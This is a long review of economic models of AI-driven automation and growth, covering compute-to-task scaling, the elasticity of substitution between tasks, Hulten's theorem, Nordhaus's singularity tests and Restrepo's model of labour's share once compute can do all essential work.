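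More recent models use S-shaped curves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, assumes that the automatable share of AI research follows such a curve in the logarithm of effective compute and approaches 100 percent without reaching it. METR's model simplifies the AI Futures Model, which has a similar curve for coding that levels off at 105 percent, so full automation happens at a finite level of compute. If the curve is logistic, the middle of METR's version looks like GATE's straight line, and its upper end behaves like Korinek and Suh's unbounded case. Data from the middle of the curve would fit all of these rules about equally well, so it is hard to tell from current progress how automation will end.

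### Evidence linking compute to tasks

Researchers have found that a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls smoothly as a power of training compute. These scaling laws are the main reason to expect a stable relationship between compute and ability, but they do not show which tasks a model with a given loss can do.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain one link between compute and success on tasks. If a task takes many steps and a model's loss determines its chance of getting each step right, its success rate on the task is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, which matches the shape of benchmark results. They also cite a general index of AI capability, built from many benchmarks, that rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. This supports using the logarithm of compute in automation rules. GATE's straight line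 also requires the S-curves of different tasks to be spread evenly along the logarithmic scale.

The same reasoning suggests that making models reliable could take a great deal of compute. With a standard scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times more training compute, so cutting it tenfold takes about 3 million times more. If employers accepted one error in 1,000 but not one in 100, that tenfold cut alone would require a larger increase in compute than GATE's entire gap. Extra inference and automatic checking can catch some errors with less compute, but AI can't necessarily take over a task that it usually gets right.

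Task length is a more direct measure. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI agents complete with 50 percent success. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Training compute grew and algorithms improved over the same period, so the trend alone does not isolate the effect of compute. To isolate it, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share nearly the same training methods.

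Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, the time horizon approximately followed a power law. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the model families. But Llama models of every size were trained on the same body of text, so some used their compute less efficiently than others. When Whitfill and his co-authors replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, the figure rose to 95 percent. The curve flattened somewhat at the top. They do not consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families and because they estimated many of the time horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

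If the time horizon is an exact power of compute, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by the same factor. Even then, the automated share rises in equal steps, as GATE's rule requires, only if economic value is spread evenly over the logarithm of task length, with as much value in tasks of one to ten hours as in tasks of ten to a hundred hours. If most work consists of short tasks, automation is fast at first and slow later. Software tasks may also be unusual, because computers can check many of the results.

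*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) covers a wider range of occupations. Workers rated AI output on thousands of labour-market tasks, and the study relates the success rate to the logarithm of task duration. Newer models had higher success rates than older ones on the same tasks, and the gains were similar in most job families. This makes a single scale of difficulty more plausible, although tasks of similar length still improved by different amounts.

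Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured economic results directly. He gave 300 professional translators 1,800 tasks to complete with one of 13 language models or without AI. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute made the translators 12.3 percent faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1 percent. Economic benefits grew with the logarithm of compute, but the experiment measured how much AI helps people and provides little evidence about when it can replace them.

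The automated share is harder to observe. GATE treats it as a hidden variable, inferred from other data. With the largest training run of early 2025 as the starting point and the maximum amount of inference, GATE's formula gives a share of about a quarter after two years if effective compute grows fiftyfold a year. If it grows only tenfold a year, the share is still 10 percent. Both growth rates are within the range of current estimates, so observers cannot yet tell how far along the curve the economy is.

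### Data, robots, adoption and new tasks

AI needs data as well as compute to learn a task, but GATE leaves out training data. Developers may run out of public text, and some skills require data from costly real-world experiments. GATE also leaves out limits on parallel computing. A training run has to update the AI model's weights in sequence, and moving data between chips takes time. The GATE paper cites work suggesting that these delays severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP of raw compute. If the lower figure were a hard ceiling, even GATE's maximum software efficiency and maximum inference would automate only 70 percent of tasks. With the higher figure, full automation would still be possible.

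Manual work is another gap, since GATE puts lifting a box and writing a contract on the same scale. Korinek and Suh defend a single scale by arguing that movement is itself a hard computing problem, and that walking over uneven ground takes far more computation than adding numbers. This may explain why physical skills are automated late, but it leaves out the cost of the robots that firms have to build and maintain for each additional digital worker that does physical work.

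The rule also describes what AI can do, but firms may take years to use it. Davidson counts a task as automatable only if firms would find it profitable to automate and could reorganise their work within a year if they made it a priority. He leaves out how long they would actually take. GATE assigns AI to a task as soon as the benefits exceed the cost of compute. Actual use is less complete than either rule would imply. Epoch AI reports that one in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI instead of to other people.

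Finally, the list of tasks in GATE is fixed, whereas past automation often created new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for AI, for example, involves describing a goal, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, which people did long before AI. This is a good argument about the point when AI has every basic human ability, because it could then do the new jobs too, but it is weaker for the period before that. If new jobs rely mostly on abilities that AI still lacks, those abilities make up a growing share of work, and the automated share rises more slowly than it would under a fixed ranking of tasks.

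## Output when some tasks still need people

AI can take over most of the tasks in an economy and still raise output only modestly if production also needs tasks that only people can do. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The argument goes back to Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure was enough to destroy the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In growth models, the gain from abundant compute depends on how much of the economy it reaches and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

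### Small changes

Suppose an economy uses X units of compute at price p and produces output Y. In competitive markets, firms buy compute until the last unit adds exactly p to output. A small increase ΔX therefore adds p × ΔX. Dividing by Y gives

ΔY/Y = (pX/Y) × (ΔX/X)

The first factor on the right is compute's cost share. If compute makes up 3 percent of all costs, 10 percent more compute raises output by 0.3 percent.

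Hulten's theorem, from a 1978 paper by Charles Hulten, applies the same reasoning to productivity. If a task becomes cheaper, TFP rises by the task's cost share times the percentage fall in its cost. The theorem holds for small changes in any efficient economy with constant returns to scale, whatever the value of σ. Firms may rearrange their inputs after the change, but small rearrangements add almost nothing because firms were already using each input where it was worth its price.

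Korinek, Jones and colleagues work through an example for 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). Labour earns 60 percent of income, AI can affect 30 percent of labour's tasks, and firms use it 40 percent of the times they perform those tasks. Each use lowers the task's cost by about 36 percent, or 0.45 in logarithms. Multiplying 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 gives a TFP gain of 3.2 percent.

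The model's exact solution is 2.9 percent. The rule gives a slightly higher figure because σ is 0.5, so tasks that become cheaper take up a smaller share of spending, and further cost reductions on them matter less. In the same scenario, GDP rises by 8.3 percent, more than TFP, mostly because automation leads firms to add capital.

### Infinitely productive tasks

Hulten's theorem breaks down for very large changes. If a task with a cost share of 2 percent became infinitely productive, the rule would imply infinite output. Jones and Tonetti derive the correct answer from the CES formula by sorting all tasks into two groups, those that machines make infinitely productive (group 1) and all the others (group 0):

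Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a₀ × Y₀^((σ−1)/σ) + a₁ × Y₁^((σ−1)/σ)

In competitive markets, each term's fraction of the right-hand side equals that group's share of GDP. Let s be the share of group 1. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the second term falls to zero as Y₁ becomes infinite. The right-hand side shrinks to 1 − s times its former size. Solving for output gives

new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

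When the share s is small, the gain is roughly σ/(1−σ) times s. At σ = 0.5 the gain is about equal to the share, so making software, which is 2 percent of GDP, infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2 percent. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level. It also covers a third of GDP, which is Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for the pay of all cognitive workers, and 95 percent.

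| σ | Software (2 percent of GDP) | Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | Cognitive work, if displaced workers move to other tasks | 95 percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 1.48 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 0.61 | 1.03 | 1.87 | 2.54 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 | 4.68 | 8,000 |

Automating all cognitive work raises output by 19 percent at σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti give 18), by 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 238 percent at σ = 0.75. The choice of σ matters little for software, but the gain from automating cognitive work is more than ten times as large at σ = 0.75 as at σ = 0.3.

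The formula assumes that output from all other tasks stays the same, so it ignores the work displaced workers do next. If half of labour moved from cognitive work to other tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48 percent instead of 19. The formula is therefore a cautious estimate for large changes, unless displaced workers stay unemployed or are much less productive in their new jobs.

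Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. At σ = 0.5, automating the first half of GDP doubles output, and raising the automated share from 95 to 99 percent multiplies output by five. At σ = 1, making even one task infinitely productive makes output infinite.

*GATE* uses a default ρ of −0.65, or a σ of about 0.61, but applies it only between labour tasks, so its results are not directly comparable with the table. If half of those tasks became infinitely productive, total labour input would rise 2.9-fold under the formula. In the common production function with α at one third, output would then roughly double, whereas it would rise by 87 percent if the same σ applied to all tasks.

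### Estimates of σ across tasks

Economists rarely measure σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from the elasticity between capital and labour. They argue that this is an upper bound, because cheaper capital also leads firms to automate new tasks, which makes capital and labour look more substitutable than the tasks are. Gechert and colleagues estimate an average capital–labour elasticity of 0.3 in a meta-analysis, and Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 for σ between tasks.

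An upper bound of 0.7 would still allow large effects. At that value, making cognitive work infinitely productive would raise output by 158 percent, even with no gain from displaced workers.

Korinek and colleagues set σ to 0.5, a value they trace to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates fall on both sides of 1. If σ were above 1, weak links would not limit output at all, so the whole argument depends on the value of σ, which researchers have measured only indirectly.

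Jones has since moved towards a lower value of σ. One calculation in Jones's essay has AI replacing half of all economic inputs and GDP rising by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. The formula gives this result at σ = 0.2, whereas the same change would double GDP at σ = 0.5.

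The elasticity may also change as compute becomes cheaper. In the model of *AI and Scale* (2026), firms pay a fixed cost to train AI for a task and a further cost each time they use it. The elasticity between labour and AI starts above 1 and falls below 1 as automation spreads, probably because cheaper compute makes many new tasks worth automating at first, but fewer remain later. The model covers computer vision, and its elasticity includes firms' decisions about what to automate, so it is not the same as σ between tasks. But it suggests that rapid substitution in the early years of AI would be weak evidence of how substitution will proceed in later decades.

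### Computing's share of income

Computers offer the closest historical comparison, because computing power grew enormously while many other inputs improved slowly. Using data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Jones and Tonetti find that information technology's share of private business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The price of computing has fallen so far that its share of income has not risen, as expected if σ is below 1.

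The static formula implies that infinite computing power on the tasks computers already do would raise business output by only 1.3 percent if σ = 0.3, or 3 percent if σ = 0.5.

A low σ alone would have made computing's share of income fall much further than it has. At σ = 0.5, if computers keep doing the same tasks, a thousandfold rise in effective computing relative to output cuts that share to a thousandth of its earlier level. The actual share has fallen by less than a third since 2000, so either σ is much closer to 1 or computers have taken over many new tasks.

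### Automation's part in past growth

Jones and Tonetti try to separate these two forces, better machines and a longer list of automated tasks. In their model, firms do each task with machines or with workers, whichever costs less, and TFP growth has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + (capital's share of income) × (machine gap)

Baseline growth comes from people getting better at their tasks and from other sources, such as better products. Switching a task from people to machines doesn't raise output at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines improve at their tasks faster than people do at theirs. The machine gap is the difference between these two rates of improvement.

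To measure the gap, Jones and Tonetti need to know when machines took over each task. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 150 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do. The tool classified each task as automated or not in each year from 1920 to 2020, and split partly automated tasks into smaller ones. They had considered hiring research assistants but decided the work would be too large and too hard to keep consistent.

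By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

The rest of the calculation uses official data. When people concentrate on fewer tasks, each task gets more labour, which raises measured labour productivity by 1/(1 − σ) times the automation rate. At σ = 0.3 and an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year, this effect is 1.43 × 1.7, or about 2.4 percent a year. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew 2.3 percent a year, so baseline growth was about −0.1 percent. TFP grew 1.2 percent a year, about 1.3 points faster than the baseline. Dividing that difference by capital's 35 percent share of income gives a machine gap of about 3.6 points a year, using unrounded data.

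This figure is a lower bound if firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines. They also study five industries, where the gap ranges from 3.2 points a year in agriculture to 9.5 in computer manufacturing.

They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, because better machines would have kept making the same tasks cheaper while the tasks still done by people limited output. At least 87 percent of later TFP growth would not have happened, and TFP would have risen about 12 percent by 2023 instead of increasing 2.4-fold.

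Past growth thus came mainly from using better machines for more tasks. The infinite-software calculation leaves out this effect because it covers only the tasks that software does today. It also treats machine progress as given, although firms would probably have spent less on better machines if they could not have used them for new tasks.

The estimates for private business change considerably with σ and with the chatbot's answers.

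| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, percent a year (at most) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machine gap, points a year (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 (at least) | 57 percent | 87 percent | 134 percent | Not reported |

A higher σ makes past automation look more important. At σ = 0.5, TFP would have fallen after 1950 without new automation. The last column is a bigger problem for the paper, because halving the automation rate removes almost all of the machine gap. Jones and Tonetti call their dating of automation "heroic" and plan to repeat the exercise many times, but repeating it would not reveal an error that the chatbot makes every time.

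The results have also changed between drafts. In *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde (2026) summarises a February seminar in which the two economists put the gap at 5 points a year and attributed around half of past growth to automation.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

A low share of income for computing may mean that rapid growth is still far away. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, turned this idea into a set of tests. He argued that the main question is how easily information can replace conventional inputs. In the CES formula, the income of compute relative to the income of other inputs changes with

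(quantity of compute / quantity of other inputs)^((σ−1)/σ)

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) is 1.25, a tenfold rise in compute relative to labor raises compute's income relative to labor's by 58 percent. If σ is 0.5, the same rise cuts compute's relative income to a tenth of its earlier level. A rising income share for a rapidly growing input is therefore a sign that σ is above 1, meaning the input substitutes easily for the other.

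Nordhaus also simulated an economy in which σ was 1.25, labour was constant and capital became 10 percent more productive each year. Capital's share slowly rose and growth accelerated, although the pace of innovation never changed. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the data contradicted four of the six predictions Nordhaus tested. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

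The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows up on these indicators, which include faster productivity growth, a rising capital share, more capital relative to output and a rising share for information capital. The lab expects information technology, including software, to account for a growing share of costs during a transition to rapid growth.

Recent data are mixed. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of US business income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, but computing's share fell over roughly the same period. Productivity growth also shows little sign of accelerating. A Federal Reserve measure of TFP that removes the effect of using workers and equipment more intensively grew just 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the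 Data*.

Later models make the income-share test harder to interpret, because capital's share can rise even when tasks are complements (σ below 1). When machines take over a task, all the income that went to its workers goes to capital instead, even if the cost saving is small. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), this shift outweighs the Baumol effect, the tendency of slowly improving tasks to take up a growing share of spending.

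The tests could also miss an acceleration in growth until productivity growth itself picked up. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline simulation, for example, growth accelerates for decades while capital's share stays near 36 percent.

Spending on AI compute has grown much faster than the economy. This spending is investment, whereas Nordhaus's indicator measures income, so part of the increase may reflect expectations that turn out to be wrong. If the investments pay off as investors hope, computing's share of income will rise too.

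### Objections and replies

Critics of the weak-link argument often accept the formula but doubt that past technologies are a good guide to AI. The blog Bayesian Investor argues that AI systems crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when what they learned on one task began to help with others. On this view, the historical record covers narrow machines, and σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. The blog forecasts general-purpose robots that match typical workers around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

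The disagreement is mainly about the automated share, s. The formula gives very large gains as s approaches 1, even when σ is low. But Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will still have to do some tasks, such as caring for a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class.

Jones also points to past predictions that underestimated how varied jobs are. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because their job involves much more than reading scans. The example is weaker evidence about AI that can learn the other parts of the job.

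Even without human bottlenecks, others would remain. Conversable Economist mentions land and natural resources, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030.

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. As other tasks become cheap, the bottlenecks take up more of total spending, so the reward for automating them grows. This could shorten the period in which they hold back growth, although a large reward doesn't guarantee that a technical solution exists.

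Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that grows with AI investment. The model already lets machines fully replace people in any task the machines can do, so digital workers would change its results only if they could do more tasks than other machines or if firms could increase their number faster. Coey's suggestion that people and machines may do bottleneck tasks together would change the model more, because better machines would then also make people more productive at those tasks. Korinek and colleagues allow for this. In their model, AI raises TFP by about the same amount whether it helps a worker or replaces one, as long as the cost saving is the same.

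A low σ does not rule out hyperbolic growth either. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model with one by Davidson and colleagues, in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Firms may also reorganise their work around AI instead of automating one task at a time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps and allows AI to carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. A firm may then give AI a step where a person has the comparative advantage, because AI already does the steps around it. The paper finds evidence that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does a neighbouring one. In the model, productivity gains are not proportional to improvements in AI, so early gains may be a poor guide to later ones.

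Their model still takes a CES form for the economy as a whole, so σ still matters when firms reorganise. But the model suggests that today's tasks may be the wrong unit for measuring σ, since firms can combine or drop some of them. Reorganisation also takes time. Jones's example is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the 2005 robot-car race held by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

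New goods are harder to fit into these models. If every task is essential, adding a new one can reduce output, because people and machines then have more tasks to cover. Jones and Tonetti avoid this by treating inventions as new ways to do old tasks. For example, farmers once tilled the soil by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. This works well for better production methods but leaves out the value people get from entirely new products. Jones and Tonetti added this value in a more complicated version and report that many of the predictions stayed the same.

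Korinek and colleagues include new tasks only as work that returns to people after automation, with no separate benefit from greater variety. If AI created many new products that people were willing to buy in place of existing ones, the economy could grow faster than a σ estimated from existing tasks would imply. GDP might also miss much of the benefit. Conversable Economist suggests that extra years of healthy life from AI-assisted medical research could matter more to people than AI's effect on economic growth.

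## Output when compute can do all essential work

Weak links limit output only while some essential work still needs people. In Restrepo's model, compute eventually does all essential work. Output can then grow as fast as compute, while workers' share of output shrinks.

### Restrepo's model

People and computers can both do each kind of work. The amount done is

workers assigned + (compute assigned) / c

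where c is the computing capacity that replaces one worker. Output depends on the amounts of all kinds of work, and doubling every amount doubles output.

In the model, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is achieved and total compute, Q, grows without limit. Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with finite compute, so c is finite for every kind of work. With AGI, firms can automate any task, but they still have to decide whether that task is the best use of their compute.

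Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. He calls all other work supplementary. Energy production, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin translate this distinction into the CES formula, where work is a bottleneck if σ is 1 or less and supplementary if σ is above 1.

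Compute eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose instead that only people did some bottleneck work, and their number was fixed. Output would keep growing as compute grew, so by the definition of a bottleneck, one more unit of that work would become ever more valuable, while a unit of compute would not become more valuable in its other uses. At some point firms would gain more by moving compute to the bottleneck than they lost elsewhere. Supplementary work may never reach this point, because its value can stay below the cost of the compute that would replace people.

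Once compute does some of every bottleneck, a worker adds exactly as much output as the compute that he or she saves. People and compute then form a single pool. If all work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = B × (Q + V)

where V is "human compute", the capacity needed to replace every worker in the most compute-intensive work that person can do. B is the output that one more unit of compute adds. If people keep some supplementary work for themselves, their contribution is somewhat smaller than their part of V would suggest, but it still stays bounded.

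As Q becomes much larger than V, the elasticity of output with respect to compute, Q/(Q + V), approaches 1, so output comes to grow at the same rate as compute. Labour's share of income, V/(Q + V), approaches zero. Wages stop growing because nobody can earn more than the cost of the compute that would replace them.

Total wages still do not fall below their level in an economy without any compute. Restrepo proves this by imagining that a small group of workers leaves the AGI economy and produces everything without compute. With constant returns to scale, they would produce as much per person as an economy without compute does. If the AGI economy paid them less than that, their leaving would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already allocate workers efficiently.

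### A two-task example

Suppose 100 workers can do two tasks, and output is the square root of the product of the amounts of each task done (σ = 1). Replacing a worker takes 1 unit of compute in the easy task and 4 units in the hard one. Without compute, 50 workers do each task and output is 50.

The first 100 units of compute take over the easy task, and its workers move to the hard one. Between 100 and 400 units, output rises with the square root of compute, and people earn half of output. At 400 units, a worker earns as much as four units of compute, so firms start using compute for the hard task too. From then on, output is (Q + 400)/4, where Q is the number of units of compute.

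| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour's share | Elasticity of output to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 percent | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 percent | 0.50 |
| 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 percent | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9 percent | 0.91 |
| 40,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1 percent | 0.99 |

Total wages double and then stop growing, but output keeps growing. σ has little effect on output. If the two tasks could not replace each other (σ = 0), output at 40,000 units of compute would be 8,080 instead of 10,100. Complementarity between tasks limits growth only if one of the tasks cannot expand.

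With 40,000 units of compute, output would be 2,000 but total wages would be 1,000 if only people could do the hard task. Automating that task would raise output fivefold and cut wages by 90 percent. Wages would still be twice their level in the economy without compute, as Restrepo's result requires. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that today's economy is already partly automated, so workers could lose from further automation even if they end up better off than with no automation.

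### Gradual and sudden transitions

Restrepo describes two extreme paths to this economy. On one, compute is the constraint, and firms know how to automate a task before they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. They first automate the work that needs the least compute. Wages for a particular skill can fall temporarily as people move out of a newly automated task, but they change smoothly, and total wages rise. The table above follows this path.

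When algorithms are the constraint, compute is plentiful and firms automate a task as soon as they learn how. Suppose the algorithm for the hard task is discovered only when the economy has 40,000 units of compute. Total wages then fall from 1,000 to 100 at once, and the value of a unit of compute jumps tenfold because it has a better use. People whose work is hard to automate earn a large premium, which they lose when compute can do the last of their tasks.

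The price of compute gives some evidence about which constraint matters more. If compute were the only constraint, the value of one unit would fall or stay level as the stock grew. In early 2026, the rental price rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40 percent rise in H100 rental prices and attributes it partly to soaring demand for Anthropic's coding tools and for open models. According to Tunguz (2026), rental prices for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months. The stock of AI chips was growing quickly, so demand must have grown even faster. This is consistent with better models creating new uses for compute, although new funding for AI companies also added to demand.

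Once the new uses existed, compute limited how far firms could pursue them. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that OpenAI decided to close its video app Sora to free capacity for coding and business products. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute". A shortage like this could soften a breakthrough's effect on wages, since firms would need time to buy the chips that replace people.

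Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and AI capabilities to limit that of others. They cite an analysis of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for decades at some tasks that could technically be automated, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The cost of a given level of language-model performance has recently fallen much faster than that.

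### Work that compute cannot do at a finite cost

Restrepo's first premise is stronger than his growth result needs, because exceptions to it undermine the result only if they are bottlenecks. Thompson and colleagues give athletes as an example of people whom compute may never replace, because spectators value human effort. They also show that output can still grow without limit if compute can do a large enough set of tasks and the remaining work is supplementary.

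Checking AI's work may be such a bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues in reply to Restrepo that people will have to set goals for AI systems, verify the results and accept liability for them. If AI work grows faster than human oversight, the economy fills up with output that looks useful but is not. In Restrepo's terms, verification would then have an infinite c, and more compute would raise output only as far as people could check it. His definition of AGI rules this out by assuming that compute can also do all the oversight.

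For physical work, Restrepo counts the energy that machines need as part of Q and assumes that computers can control whatever equipment a task requires. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) divides work into cognitive and physical tasks that each receive half of income. In its model, replacing an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ FLOP in cognitive tasks and 10²¹ FLOP in physical ones. The model starts with 10²² FLOP of compute per year, which grows about 22 percent a year.

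In this example, compute takes over all cognitive work after 11.5 years, and people move to physical work. Compute can't start to replace them there until after 92 years. Between those two points, labour's share stays at one half, and output grows at half the rate of compute. Bara puts labour's share at zero by year 100, but Restrepo's formula gives about 17 percent for that year, because human compute is still a fifth as large as machine compute.

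The century-long transition depends on unrealistic inputs. Bara gives the world's AI compute as 10²² FLOP per second, but the example uses 10²² FLOP per year, which makes the stock about 30 million times too small. The example also has only half a million full-time workers. With 3.5 billion workers and the actual stock of 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year, physical automation would begin after about 47 years at Bara's growth rate, or after 22 years if compute grew 53 percent a year.

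With the same correction, the cognitive figure implies that the world already has hundreds of times the compute needed to replace all cognitive workers, since one H100 can perform 10¹⁴ FLOP in a tenth of a second. Either cognitive work needs far more compute than Bara assumes, or algorithms are the main constraint. The physical figure is much higher, at about 280 H100s running continuously for each worker replaced, and it leaves out the cost of robots.

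Restrepo's model already allows c to differ between tasks, so a high but finite c in some tasks only delays his result. Bara's more important case is a physical bottleneck, where c is infinite. Labour's share of income then stays at one half forever, and the elasticity of output with respect to compute never rises above one half.

### How much compute is enough

No physical resource can grow forever, but the second premise doesn't have to hold literally, because compute only has to become much larger than human compute. Restrepo puts one person's compute at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, based on estimates for the brain. Eight billion people would therefore have 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP per second, or roughly 400 to 400,000 times the capacity of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. If compute grew 53 percent a year, it would match human compute after 14 to 30 years. Labour's share would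 then be one half, provided the necessary algorithms existed.

Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ FLOP per second, far above any ceiling for computing on Earth. His conclusion about labour's share of income also holds at GATE's default heat ceiling, where human compute would be at most about 0.1 percent of the total. At GATE's low ceiling, labour's share could range from 0.3 percent to three quarters, depending on how much compute it takes to replace a person.

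Compute could also stop growing well before it reached a physical limit. Thompson and colleagues point out that improvement in the performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors slowed from 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. AI chips have improved much faster recently, but they face similar limits on how small their parts can be. If AI remained more expensive than people for the remaining tasks, firms would have little reason to keep buying compute, and the economy could settle with people still doing much of the work.

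Restrepo also treats the growth of compute as given. If compute kept growing 53 percent a year, output in his model would eventually grow at the same rate, which counts as explosive. The model leaves out how the economy would pay for the added compute, and Thompson and colleagues urge researchers to include the production of compute.

### Land, energy and other fixed inputs

The third condition is that compute and people are the only scarce inputs. Suppose compute already does all essential work, but a fixed input such as land earns 5 percent of income. The table shows how output and wages change if compute then grows a thousandfold, leaving out the small contribution of workers. Both start at 1.

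| σ between compute and the fixed input | Output | Elasticity of output to compute afterwards | Wage for work that compute can also do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed input | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 906 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 708 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

If σ is 1 or higher, a fixed input with a small income share barely slows growth. If σ is 0.5, the fixed input limits output as people did before, and output can never rise more than 20-fold, however much compute the economy has.

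Wages fall in all three cases with a fixed input. As compute grows, each unit becomes less valuable because more units share the same land, and a worker earns only as much as the compute that could do the same job. Benzell objects to Restrepo's wage result because AI could use up the natural resources people need, leaving workers who wanted to return to the old way of producing with nothing to work with. He still gives a 70 percent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin gives 80 percent.

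Restrepo accepts that his wage result fails when other inputs are scarce. He replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. A higher total helps workers only if they own some of those inputs or receive part of the income from them.

Rents may rise or fall as automated goods get cheaper. In the model of *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), cheaper goods raise the price of a fixed asset only if people spend less on those goods in total, which leaves them more money to bid for the asset. If people buy so much more at the lower prices that their total spending on the goods rises, rents fall.

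Energy is scarce now. In Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026), the head of a cloud company says customers have already claimed all the power available through 2026. But the energy supply can grow, so land, minerals and the planet's capacity to shed heat are better examples of inputs that could permanently limit output.

### If people insist on human providers

Some services may be valuable because a person provides them. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects a growing share of spending to go to a "relational sector" of such services. Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether patients would still insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI system that matched the best therapists, knew each patient perfectly and never got tired.

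A mild preference for human services could be enough to reverse his result on income shares. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives an example in which a person's well-being is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much well-being, but people eventually have so many that another one is worth almost nothing. If L stays at 1, labour's share of spending is 9 percent when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

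The elasticity of output to compute would then fall towards zero, because it equals the share of spending that goes to what compute produces. Machines could keep rapidly increasing their production of goods with little effect on GDP measured at current prices.

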